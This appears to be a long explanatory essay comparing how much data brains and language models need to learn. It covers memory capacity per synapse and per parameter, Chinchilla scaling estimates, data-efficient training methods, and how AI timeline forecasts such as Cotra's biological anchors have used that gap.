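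Whether the brain has more synapses than data depends on what counts as data. If we count only what people can report, at 10 bits per waking second, a person takes in about 15 billion bits in 70 years. The brain has nearly 7,000 synapses for each of those bits, far more than it needs to store them. But the eyes send the brain roughly 12 million bits a second. Counting those gives about 180 bits per synapse, far too many for the brain to keep a full recording of what a person sees.

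### Why language models recall more facts

Hinton has also compared people with language models, which have fewer connections. Fortune (2023) reports his view that GPT-4, with at most a trillion connections, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In an interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, he says that knowing more with fewer connections suggests chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into them.

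Several experiments have measured how much a language model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no general rules to learn, so the models could only memorise them. The researchers calculated the amount stored as the difference between the number of bits needed to write down the sequences without the model and with it. This amount grew with the amount of training data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

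In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on short biographies of invented people. The biographies contained facts that a model could later be asked about, such as a person's birthday, university and employer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured how many random labels a small transformer could learn.

| What the model learned | Bits stored per parameter | Source |
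|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random tokens, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 | Morris and colleagues |
| Facts that appeared 1,000 times in training | 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Facts that appeared 100 times in training | 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Facts, after reducing each parameter to 4 bits | 0.7 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Random labels | 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

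Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits hardly increased how much the models stored. A connection can therefore take many more values than the network uses for memory. The 24 or 26 strengths of a synapse may likewise be more than the brain uses for memory.

These figures make Hinton's "hundreds of times more" plausible. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold 3.2 trillion bits of facts. That is about 100 times what a person could take in over 100 years by Zheng and Meister's estimate, and 3,200 times what Landauer thought people retain. A real model probably stores less, because many facts are rare in its training text and much of the text is useless. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much knowledge from useful facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. When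 the useful text was labelled, as a web address labels a page, they stored half as much.

Hinton's inference about better learning is less secure, because the models have also had far more to learn from. At 2 bits per synapse, 100 trillion synapses could hold 2 × 10^14 bits, and a person taking in 10 bits per waking second would need about 950,000 years to fill them. People would therefore know fewer facts than a language model even if their synapses stored information just as efficiently. The comparison does show that training packs a lot of information into each of a language model's connections, but that is different from learning a lot from each example, which people usually do better.

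Deep networks need more parameters to store more facts, as the limits on storage would suggest. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters factual questions whose answers nobody could work out, such as the year in which an obscure museum opened. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Newer models do reason much better than older ones of the same size, because skills, unlike most arbitrary facts, can be compressed.

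### What survives of the argument

The counting argument shows that the brain can't keep a separate entry for every sentence or scene a person could recognise. But deep networks don't do this either, so the argument isn't evidence that current AI methods are missing something basic.

Other evidence suggests that brains may learn and store patterns differently from deep networks. Hinton says in the AIhub interview that the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each parameter in a network contributed to an error, partly because he sees no way for the brain to send errors back through time while processing a continuous stream of images. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a process in the hippocampus that changes connections over several seconds and may let animals form a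 memory in a single attempt, rather than through the many small steps of ordinary network training.

People and language models also learn under nearly opposite conditions. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly what Zheng and Meister think a person could take in over 100 years. The training text is about 2,000 times larger than the model's capacity, whereas a person's synapses could hold more than 10,000 times what the person takes in.

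When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room, and only then began to generalise well. One explanation is that a model without enough room to store every passage has to rely on what the passages have in common. A shortage of room can't be the only cause of generalisation, because Hinton's digit network had plenty of room and people seem to as well. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes that the brain's huge surplus of connections lets people generalise well from little data but leaves them remembering few details.

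## What explains the gap, and can known methods narrow it?

No single explanation accounts for the whole gap in total data. The genome, for example, is far too small to hold what a trained network learns. By the standard formula, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data a well-proportioned language model needs by a factor of only 7 to 9. Methods that use more computing on each example have reduced the text a small model needs by a factor of about five, and have let programs learn some video games as fast as a person. Language models have improved quickly since early 2026, but the published figures don't show whether they now learn more from each token.

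### What a genome can hold

One common explanation is that evolution did the pretraining, so a baby starts with much of what a language model has to learn. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to store, so the genome holds at most 750 megabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which would be the size if each letter took a whole byte. Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active.

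By the estimates in the previous section, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 terabytes, which would have to be compressed about 80,000-fold to fit in a genome. A genome therefore can't list trained connection strengths, and Patel concludes that people must do the equivalent of parameter training during their lifetimes.

A genome can, however, contain rules such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", which take few bits and can set up billions of connections. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested this kind of compression by having small networks generate the weights of much larger ones. The large networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. In some cases the compression was several orders of magnitude, but the tasks were far simpler than those a brain handles.

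The genome's six billion bits are also a lot of information compared with the 30 billion or so that Zheng and Meister estimate a person can show they have learned over 100 years. Most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, but even a few million well-chosen bits could rule out a huge number of hypotheses before a person sees the first example.

Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues evolution's more important discovery was the brain's loss functions. A loss function defines what counts as an error, and so determines what training improves. Language models are usually pretrained with one, which measures how badly they predict the next token. A brain may have many, including innate rewards that direct attention to useful things. Newborn babies, for example, turn towards patterns that resemble faces. Newly hatched chicks tend to stay near the first object they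 see, which gives them days of practice at recognising it from different angles.

Innate rewards would fit easily into a genome, but nobody has measured how much data they save. GPT-BERT trains on two kinds of prediction and beats GPT-2 on grammar, which is weak evidence that extra goals can help, since the two models also differ in other ways. Patel adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models still seem to need so many examples for each new skill after pretraining.

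### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger networks learn more from the same data, and the brain has more synapses than any current language model has parameters. Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Researchers can estimate how much this difference matters using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss from its size and its amount of data. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) shows these relationships as straight lines on charts where both axes are logarithmic.

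The best-known formula comes from work at DeepMind by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, and takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

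The saving from unlimited parameters follows in five steps.

1. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data.
2. That change lowers the size term by α% of its value and raises the data term by β% of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel, so α × (size term) = β × (data term).
3. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.
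4. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss is back where it started.
5. The data term is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Patel's "factor of ~10" comes from this calculation.

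Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, found that these constants were wrong when they refitted the formula to data recovered from the original charts. The published constants fitted the data badly and disagreed with the DeepMind team's two other methods. The stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken over 600,000 training runs, and the team had done a few hundred. The corrected exponents are about 0.348 and 0.366, which lower the saving to 7.1.

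The table extends the calculation to two other cases. The last row starts from a model that has a tenth of the best number of parameters for its computing budget and is trained on ten times as much data.

| Change | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the parameters, to match the brain's synapses | 4.5 times | 4.1 times |
| Unlimited parameters | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |
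| Unlimited parameters, starting from a model that is too small for its data | about 200 times | about 160 times |

The last row matters because companies deliberately train models that are small for their data, since small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models have up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla formula recommends, which is the ratio in that row. Patel's tenfold limit therefore doesn't apply to the most extreme of these models. Part of the larger saving comes only from reversing the decision to use extra data in place of extra parameters. The saving is still large enough to matter if one counts sensory input, which puts the gap between people and models at 100 to a few thousand times, but it is tiny next to the gap in words, which is at least 50,000 times.

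All of these numbers come from using the formula far outside the range of DeepMind's models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data don't affect each other. The web page *scaling laws* notes that this assumption starts to fail for models such as Llama 3 8B, which trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one in which the two shortages interact. On one set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times as large when it predicted the loss of models bigger than those it was fitted to.

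The formula also describes one way of training, in which a model reads most of its text once. Patel infers from the formula that people are on a different scaling curve. If so, the difference could come from how the brain learns or how it uses its size.

### Very large networks trained on little data

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that the brain is an enormous network that trains aggressively on a small, varied set of experiences. The learning rate sets the size of each change to a network's parameters, and in ordinary training it is kept low enough for the error to fall steadily. Gwern suggests that the brain uses a very high rate. The large changes would push the network out of any solution that depends on memorised details, until it reached one that works broadly. Until then, it would perform badly and remember little.

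This could explain why people remember almost nothing of their first years. Children who lose a large part of the brain early can still develop surprisingly well, which suggests the brain has many more connections than it needs.

Gwern prefers this idea to the theory that neurons follow some better learning rule. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and in his account none has clearly beaten backpropagation. The human brain also looks much like an enlarged primate brain, with no obvious new mechanism. Both points are weak evidence against a better rule, because researchers may not have found it and other primates could share it.

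He considers his own proposal "unlikely". To test it, he suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising the learning rate very high and lowering it again. If the proposal is right, these models should be unusually good at arithmetic and at classifying small images. They should also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network but hardly affect a person. If an ordinary very large model generalised no better after such training, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

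### Getting more out of the same text

Smaller experiments have already tested part of this by giving models a fixed amount of text and as much computing as they could use. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes through a text are almost as good as training on the same amount of new text. The benefit of further passes then fades quickly and is gone by about 40.

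Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues went further in their 2025 paper *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens, which is Patel's estimate for a person by adulthood. With ordinary settings, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually made the models worse because they overfitted. When the researchers penalised large parameter values about 30 times as strongly as usual, bigger models became steadily better again. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers extended the trend to unlimited computing and estimated that the combination could match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less data.

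This result partly supports Gwern, because it shows that very large networks can keep improving on little data if the training prevents memorisation. But the gains approached a limit, and a fivefold gain closes only a small part of the gap. The experiment also didn't test his whole proposal, because it didn't use the very high learning rates he has in mind.

A model can also write additional training text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang, Aonan Zhang and colleagues first trained a model to write a document when given a related one from the same collection. It might learn, for example, how a review relates to the paper it discusses. The model then wrote many new documents, and the researchers trained a fresh model on these and the originals together. This gave roughly half the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. The new documents added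 no outside facts, so the gain must come from making connections between documents easier to learn.

Language models can benefit from practice on data that contains no language. Dan Lee, Seungwook Han and colleagues reported in 2026 on models that started with data from neural cellular automata. These are grids in which a small random network decides each cell's next state from its neighbours' current states. A model can only predict such a grid by working out its rule from the earlier steps. After 164 million tokens of this, models learned ordinary text up to 1.6 times as fast. Starting instead with 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. This suggests that a model's first billions of words partly teach it a general habit of looking for rules, which it could learn from far less data and without text. People might get a similar start from evolution or from their first months of looking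 around, but the experiment provides little evidence about that.

### Practising in a learned model of the world

A person learning to drive can imagine braking too late without doing it. A program can do something similar with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. The program learns this model from real experience, then improves its decisions by trying out actions inside the model.

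EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang, Shaohuai Liu and colleagues described in 2024, learns Atari video games this way. It gets 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The usual human comparison is a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. On a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, EfficientZero V2's median score was 129%, so it did better than the tester in at least half of the games. The results were uneven, as its approximate scores in four of the games show.

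| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 400 | 30 |
| Pong | 21 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

In Breakout and Pong, a player hits a ball and soon finds out whether it worked. Useful rewards are rare in Private Eye, where a detective has to search many streets for clues. A person already knows what a detective is looking for, but the program has to come across a reward before it can learn anything about how to get one.

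The wins are still strong evidence against the idea that neural networks always need far more experience than people, because the program started with no knowledge of the world and the tester had a lifetime of it. But the program uses a lot of computing, since it goes over the same experiences many times and tries out many imagined moves before each real one. Steven Byrnes objects to leaving this extra practice out of the comparison. A person who replays a memory isn't taking in much else at the time, so in people imagined practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it. This objection matters for a theory of how people learn, but it matters less to someone who has plenty of computing and little data.

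Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, applies the method to the open-world game Minecraft. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside its world model. It was the first program to find a diamond without practising in the real game. Finding one takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI program, but 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play, and it found a diamond in only 0.7% of its attempts.

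### Built-in objects and goals

Dubey and colleagues found that people become much slower at a game when they can no longer see what is an object. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues instead gave a program the kind of knowledge that people use. Their program assumes that a game consists of objects of different types, that objects of one type behave alike, that some objects pursue goals, and that collisions have consequences. It explores by trying to touch objects whose effects it hasn't learned, works out rules that explain what it has observed, and uses them to plan.

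The researchers tested it on 90 simple Atari-style games. It learned new games in minutes, about as efficiently as people did, while standard deep-learning programs needed far more play. This is the clearest demonstration that the right prior can close the gap in a narrow field.

However, the program received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in a picture. It also expressed its theories in a language close to the one the games were written in, so the true rules of every game were among those it could consider. As with the program that draws Omniglot characters, the designers supplied much of the knowledge that the program would otherwise have had to learn. The result doesn't show how a learner could acquire such a prior for kitchens or contract law.

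### Choosing what to learn from

Children can look where they like and ask questions, while a language model in pretraining reads whatever its developers supply. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, among a million equally spaced values. If it can choose each test, it can halve the range every time and finish after about 20 tests, whereas with random tests it will need about a million before two of them fall right next to the answer.

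Gwern accepts that such an advantage could explain the whole gap, but doubts that children use it well, since they repeat the same videos and seem to explore new games mostly at random. He once spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound. But in a 2012 laboratory study, Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that infants of seven and eight months look away sooner from events that are very predictable or very surprising, so they spend more time on those they might learn from.

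Both observations can be true, since a child may choose sensibly from moment to moment and still repeat a favourite video all week. Choice also helps less in ordinary life than in the halving example, where every test has a clear answer that rules out half of the possibilities. Few questions a child can ask about language or other people have such clear answers or rule out so much.

### Fast and slow memory

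The brain seems to use different systems for remembering an event and for learning general patterns. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the cortex changes slowly. The hippocampus later replays these experiences to the cortex, mixed with older ones, so that new learning doesn't wipe out what the cortex has already learned. Ordinary neural networks have only the slow system, which fits with their tendency to forget old skills when they are trained on new ones.

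In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found a trigger for fast changes in the mouse hippocampus. One long burst of electrical activity in a cell can strengthen the inputs that were active shortly before or after it, so that the cell starts responding to a place it hadn't responded to before. Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass built a simple model of this in 2025, in which each synapse is either on or off and an occasional random signal determines which cells learn at a given moment. The model can store a pattern after one exposure and later recover it from an incomplete cue.

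This helps to explain how a person can remember a new face or where the car is parked. It explains much less convincingly how little data people need in total. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened during the day, but they had attended ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and factual knowledge were low average to average. If fast hippocampal storage were the main reason people can learn a language from so few words, these three should not have been able to learn one this well.

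The cortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for several weeks to find different flavours of food in different places. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial. They still remembered these pairs after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, although such memories normally depend on it for weeks. So part of what looks like a special fast memory is the benefit of prior knowledge.

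### Better use of computing or better use of data?

AI researchers usually measure progress in learning methods by how much computing a given result requires, which is how Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* defines algorithmic progress. A method may halve the computing by training on half as much text, using a smaller network or wasting less arithmetic, but only training on less text makes the model more sample-efficient.

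Patel and Han tried to separate some of these causes. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text cut the computing needed for the same score by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods cut it by only 3.7. If model size and data shrink in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, that 3.7-fold saving means six years of published improvements to models and training methods cut the data needed by a factor of about 1.9.

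The experiment may understate how much the work on models contributed, because many inventions of those years mainly made very large training runs possible. Better text may also matter less to large models, which have more room for useless material. The 12-fold gain comes from more careful selection of the training text, which happens outside the model, so it isn't evidence of a better learner. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked, while a recent one comes from the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text will improve a model.

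Results from a public contest are more encouraging. Entrants try to train a small GPT-2-type model to a fixed loss on the same kind of web text as quickly as possible. The starting version read 10 billion tokens, and within about a year the leading entries needed fewer than one billion. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds that most of the speed-up in these contests came from doing less computation, and only a little from running it faster. Using about a tenth of the text is a real gain in sample efficiency, but nobody had tuned the starting version for this purpose, and improvements to such small models often shrink at larger scale.

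For leading models, the best public evidence is their average loss per token, also called log-perplexity. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on its own private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce major new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to a choice among 2.1.

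In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 was almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in between must therefore have come from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, and from models that reason at length before answering.

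The sudden change has several possible causes. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten again. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens cover more text on average, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress.

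Other companies' figures make a pure measurement error less likely. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's private code, with the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a falling curve for Anthropic's models too. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR concluded that more computing power didn't explain the change, and that a new supply of data might have started it but couldn't have kept it going.

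A model's loss can fall because it learns more from each token, trains on more text, or has more parameters. OpenAI did not publish how many parameters each model had or how many tokens it was trained on, so we can't tell how much each of these helped its models reach 0.76. The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, and a small drop means more the closer a model is to that limit. To find out whether leading models are becoming more sample-efficient, a company would have to train models with its old and new methods on the same text and publish how many tokens each method needs to reach the same loss.

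## How have forecasters used the comparison?

Forecasters have used the fact that machines learn slowly to predict very different dates for advanced AI. The most detailed forecast to use it, from 2020, gave a 50% chance that AI that transforms the economy would arrive by about 2052. That date now looks too late, mainly because the forecast underestimated how fast training methods would improve, and less because of its assumptions about data. Other writers conclude from the gap between people and machines that human-level AI is far off, or that one new algorithm could produce it suddenly and cheaply. So far, predictions that slow-learning machines would stay weak have mostly been wrong about mathematics and puzzles, but more accurate about robots and learning on the job.

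### From a brain to a date

Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil used to estimate how much computing the brain does, then predict when a machine that powerful would cost about $1,000. Their dates for human-level AI mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that these forecasts left out the computing needed to find the program the machine should run. A neural network's program comes from training, so the amount of computing depends on how much data the network needs.

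Cotra posted her own forecast in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux". She asked when somebody could afford to train one model that, running in many copies, would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her draft became known as the biological anchors report because it uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate how much computing the training might take.

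*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the report, explains the main calculation:

1. A brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, if each synapse fires about once a second and each firing counts as one to ten operations.
2. An artificial network of similar ability needs about ten times as many, because engineers' designs usually start out less efficient than evolved ones. An eye, for instance, is more compact than a camera.
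3. At about ten operations per parameter, the network has 10^15 parameters.
4. Scaling laws fitted to existing models give the number of training examples for a network of this size, which is on the order of 100 trillion.

The computing needed for training is then

C = F × D × H

where F is the number of operations per second (10^16), D is the number of examples (10^14), and H is how many seconds of experience make up one example. This gives 10^30 × H operations.

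H is the hardest of these to estimate. A language model gets feedback after every word it predicts, so H is about one second or less. A StarCraft player who learns whether she has won only at the end of a ten-minute game gets one example every 600 seconds. Someone starting a company might wait ten years to learn whether it succeeded.

Even with one-second examples, the calculation assumes that the network needs about three million years of experience. That is 100,000 times what a person has had by the age of 32, and close to the ratio of a leading model's training text to the words a person hears. So the gap between people and machines is one of the forecast's central assumptions.

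Cotra combined this calculation with three other ways of estimating the computing. The table shows typical values for each method and the weight she gave it, taken from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
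| Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

The first row, the "lifetime anchor", assumes that a machine could learn from about as much experience as a person. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^24 in 32 years (a billion seconds), only about ten times as many as it took to train GPT-3. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28, partly to allow for inefficient engineering, and still gave this anchor little weight. She told Filan that models "always take longer to learn that task than humans do", so learning this efficiently would require a real break with existing methods. She also thought that if transformative AI took so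 little computation, somebody would probably have built it already.

Steven Byrnes disagreed with the first of these reasons in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021). He argued that we can infer little from current models about what a brain-like algorithm would need, since it would presumably learn about as efficiently as a brain. His reply is fair, but it doesn't make the lifetime anchor more likely unless somebody finds such an algorithm soon.

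### A thousand times more or less data

Suppose that training requires 10^33 operations with 2020 methods. If the model needs a thousandth of the data, the requirement falls to 10^30, and if it needs a thousand times as much, the requirement rises to 10^36. How far this moves the forecast date depends on how fast "effective computing" grows, which combines cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient methods.

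According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that in the long run the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, training efficiency would double every two to three years, and spending would double every two years. Together these make effective computing grow about 2.5-fold a year. She expected faster growth in the first few years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts her expected growth at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. The table starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and applies each annual growth rate.

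| Operations needed | 2.5-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2038 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10^33 | 2046 | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10^36 | 2053 | 2043 | 2033 |

A thousandfold change in the amount of data needed moves the date by about eight years at the slowest growth rate and by three at the fastest. With 10^33 operations, replacing the growth Cotra expected with the growth that happened also moves the date by eight years. The table is much simpler than her model, which spread probability across many values and capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output. But it shows why people who disagree greatly about how much data machines need can still reach similar dates.

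All of this assumes that computing can supply the data. It can for chess, because a program can play against itself as often as needed. But 100 trillion examples of 17 minutes each add up to about three billion years of experience, and for many jobs no amount of computing can produce that experience unless somebody builds a good simulation. Cotra told Filan that missing data and training environments could delay transformative AI beyond the date when the computing became affordable. If a model can learn a skill only from real people or machines, needing a thousand times less data could make training possible this year when it would otherwise be impossible.

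### How the forecast has changed

The 2020 model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimates to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her threshold for what would count as transformative, AI had improved faster than she expected, and she had become more optimistic about training on short examples.

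One revision went the other way. Cotra had assumed, based on the scaling laws available in 2020, that a network with ten times the parameters needs 6.3 times as much data, but the Chinchilla results of 2022 implied that it needs ten times as much. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether text would run out, citing an estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens were publicly available. Developers have since trained models on as many as 40 trillion tokens, so this limit turned out to be much less strict than it looked.

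In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against real data in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but they expected training methods to become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score fell 44-fold in seven years, and had assumed slower progress to be cautious. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

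With the corrected growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a sign that the approach was sound and one number was wrong. That may be right, but 2030 hasn't arrived, and agreement with most current forecasters is a weak test. The correction also provides little evidence on whether machines have come to learn more like people, since it concerns computing rather than data.

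Cotra, who now works at METR, has continued to underestimate progress. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She gave about a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research during 2026.

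METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while H in Cotra's model is the amount of experience in one training example. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with later practice on longer tasks, can now do work that takes a person many hours. This suggests that a model doesn't need 100 trillion examples of a long task to learn to do it. The two rows of Cotra's table with the longest examples for a brain-sized network, which together carried half the weight, therefore look too pessimistic for software. They could still be right for skills that take months of feedback to learn.

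Some newer forecasts start from these measurements instead of from the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a model that uses time horizons to set how much effective computing AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. These models can produce a date without assuming anything about how fast people learn.

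### Different conclusions from the same gap

Byrnes argued in 2025 that somebody will eventually find an algorithm much closer to the brain's, and that human-level AI will then need only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card, even for training. Because this would be cheap, it could happen with little warning. His estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need. By Cotra's figures, a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would take 32 years to repeat a person's first 32 years of learning. For human-level AI to be trained on one card in a reasonable time, the brain would have to do much less computing than she assumed. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces his revised series of posts, says that today's language models still have large gaps in planning and carrying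 out long projects by themselves, and that a focus on benchmarks can hide these gaps.

Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, putting the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard takes general intelligence to mean learning quickly from little data, so a large stock of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. Bouchard compares its 60,000 years of self-play with the 23 years of practice a professional would have after doing nothing but play since birth, which would mean people learn more than 2,500 times faster. Using the estimate of 13,300 years derived from DeepMind's figures, the ratio is about 580, which is still large.

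Bouchard argues more convincingly that AlphaStar wouldn't adapt after training. It might win a best-of-five match, but over a hundred games in a month, a top player would find its weaknesses. Bouchard also argues that some data doesn't exist. For example, hardly any psychotherapy sessions are recorded because they are private, so a system that needs a thousand times more examples than a student therapist may never get them.

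Bouchard also argues that more computing can't make up the difference, citing Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the past growth in reinforcement learning for language models would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That calculation assumes training doesn't become more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, as Astral Codex Ten reports for AI training in general, the same result would take about 1/2,000 as much computing after seven years. Reinforcement learning may not improve that fast, but the possibility alone makes odds of 1 in 1,000 hard to defend.

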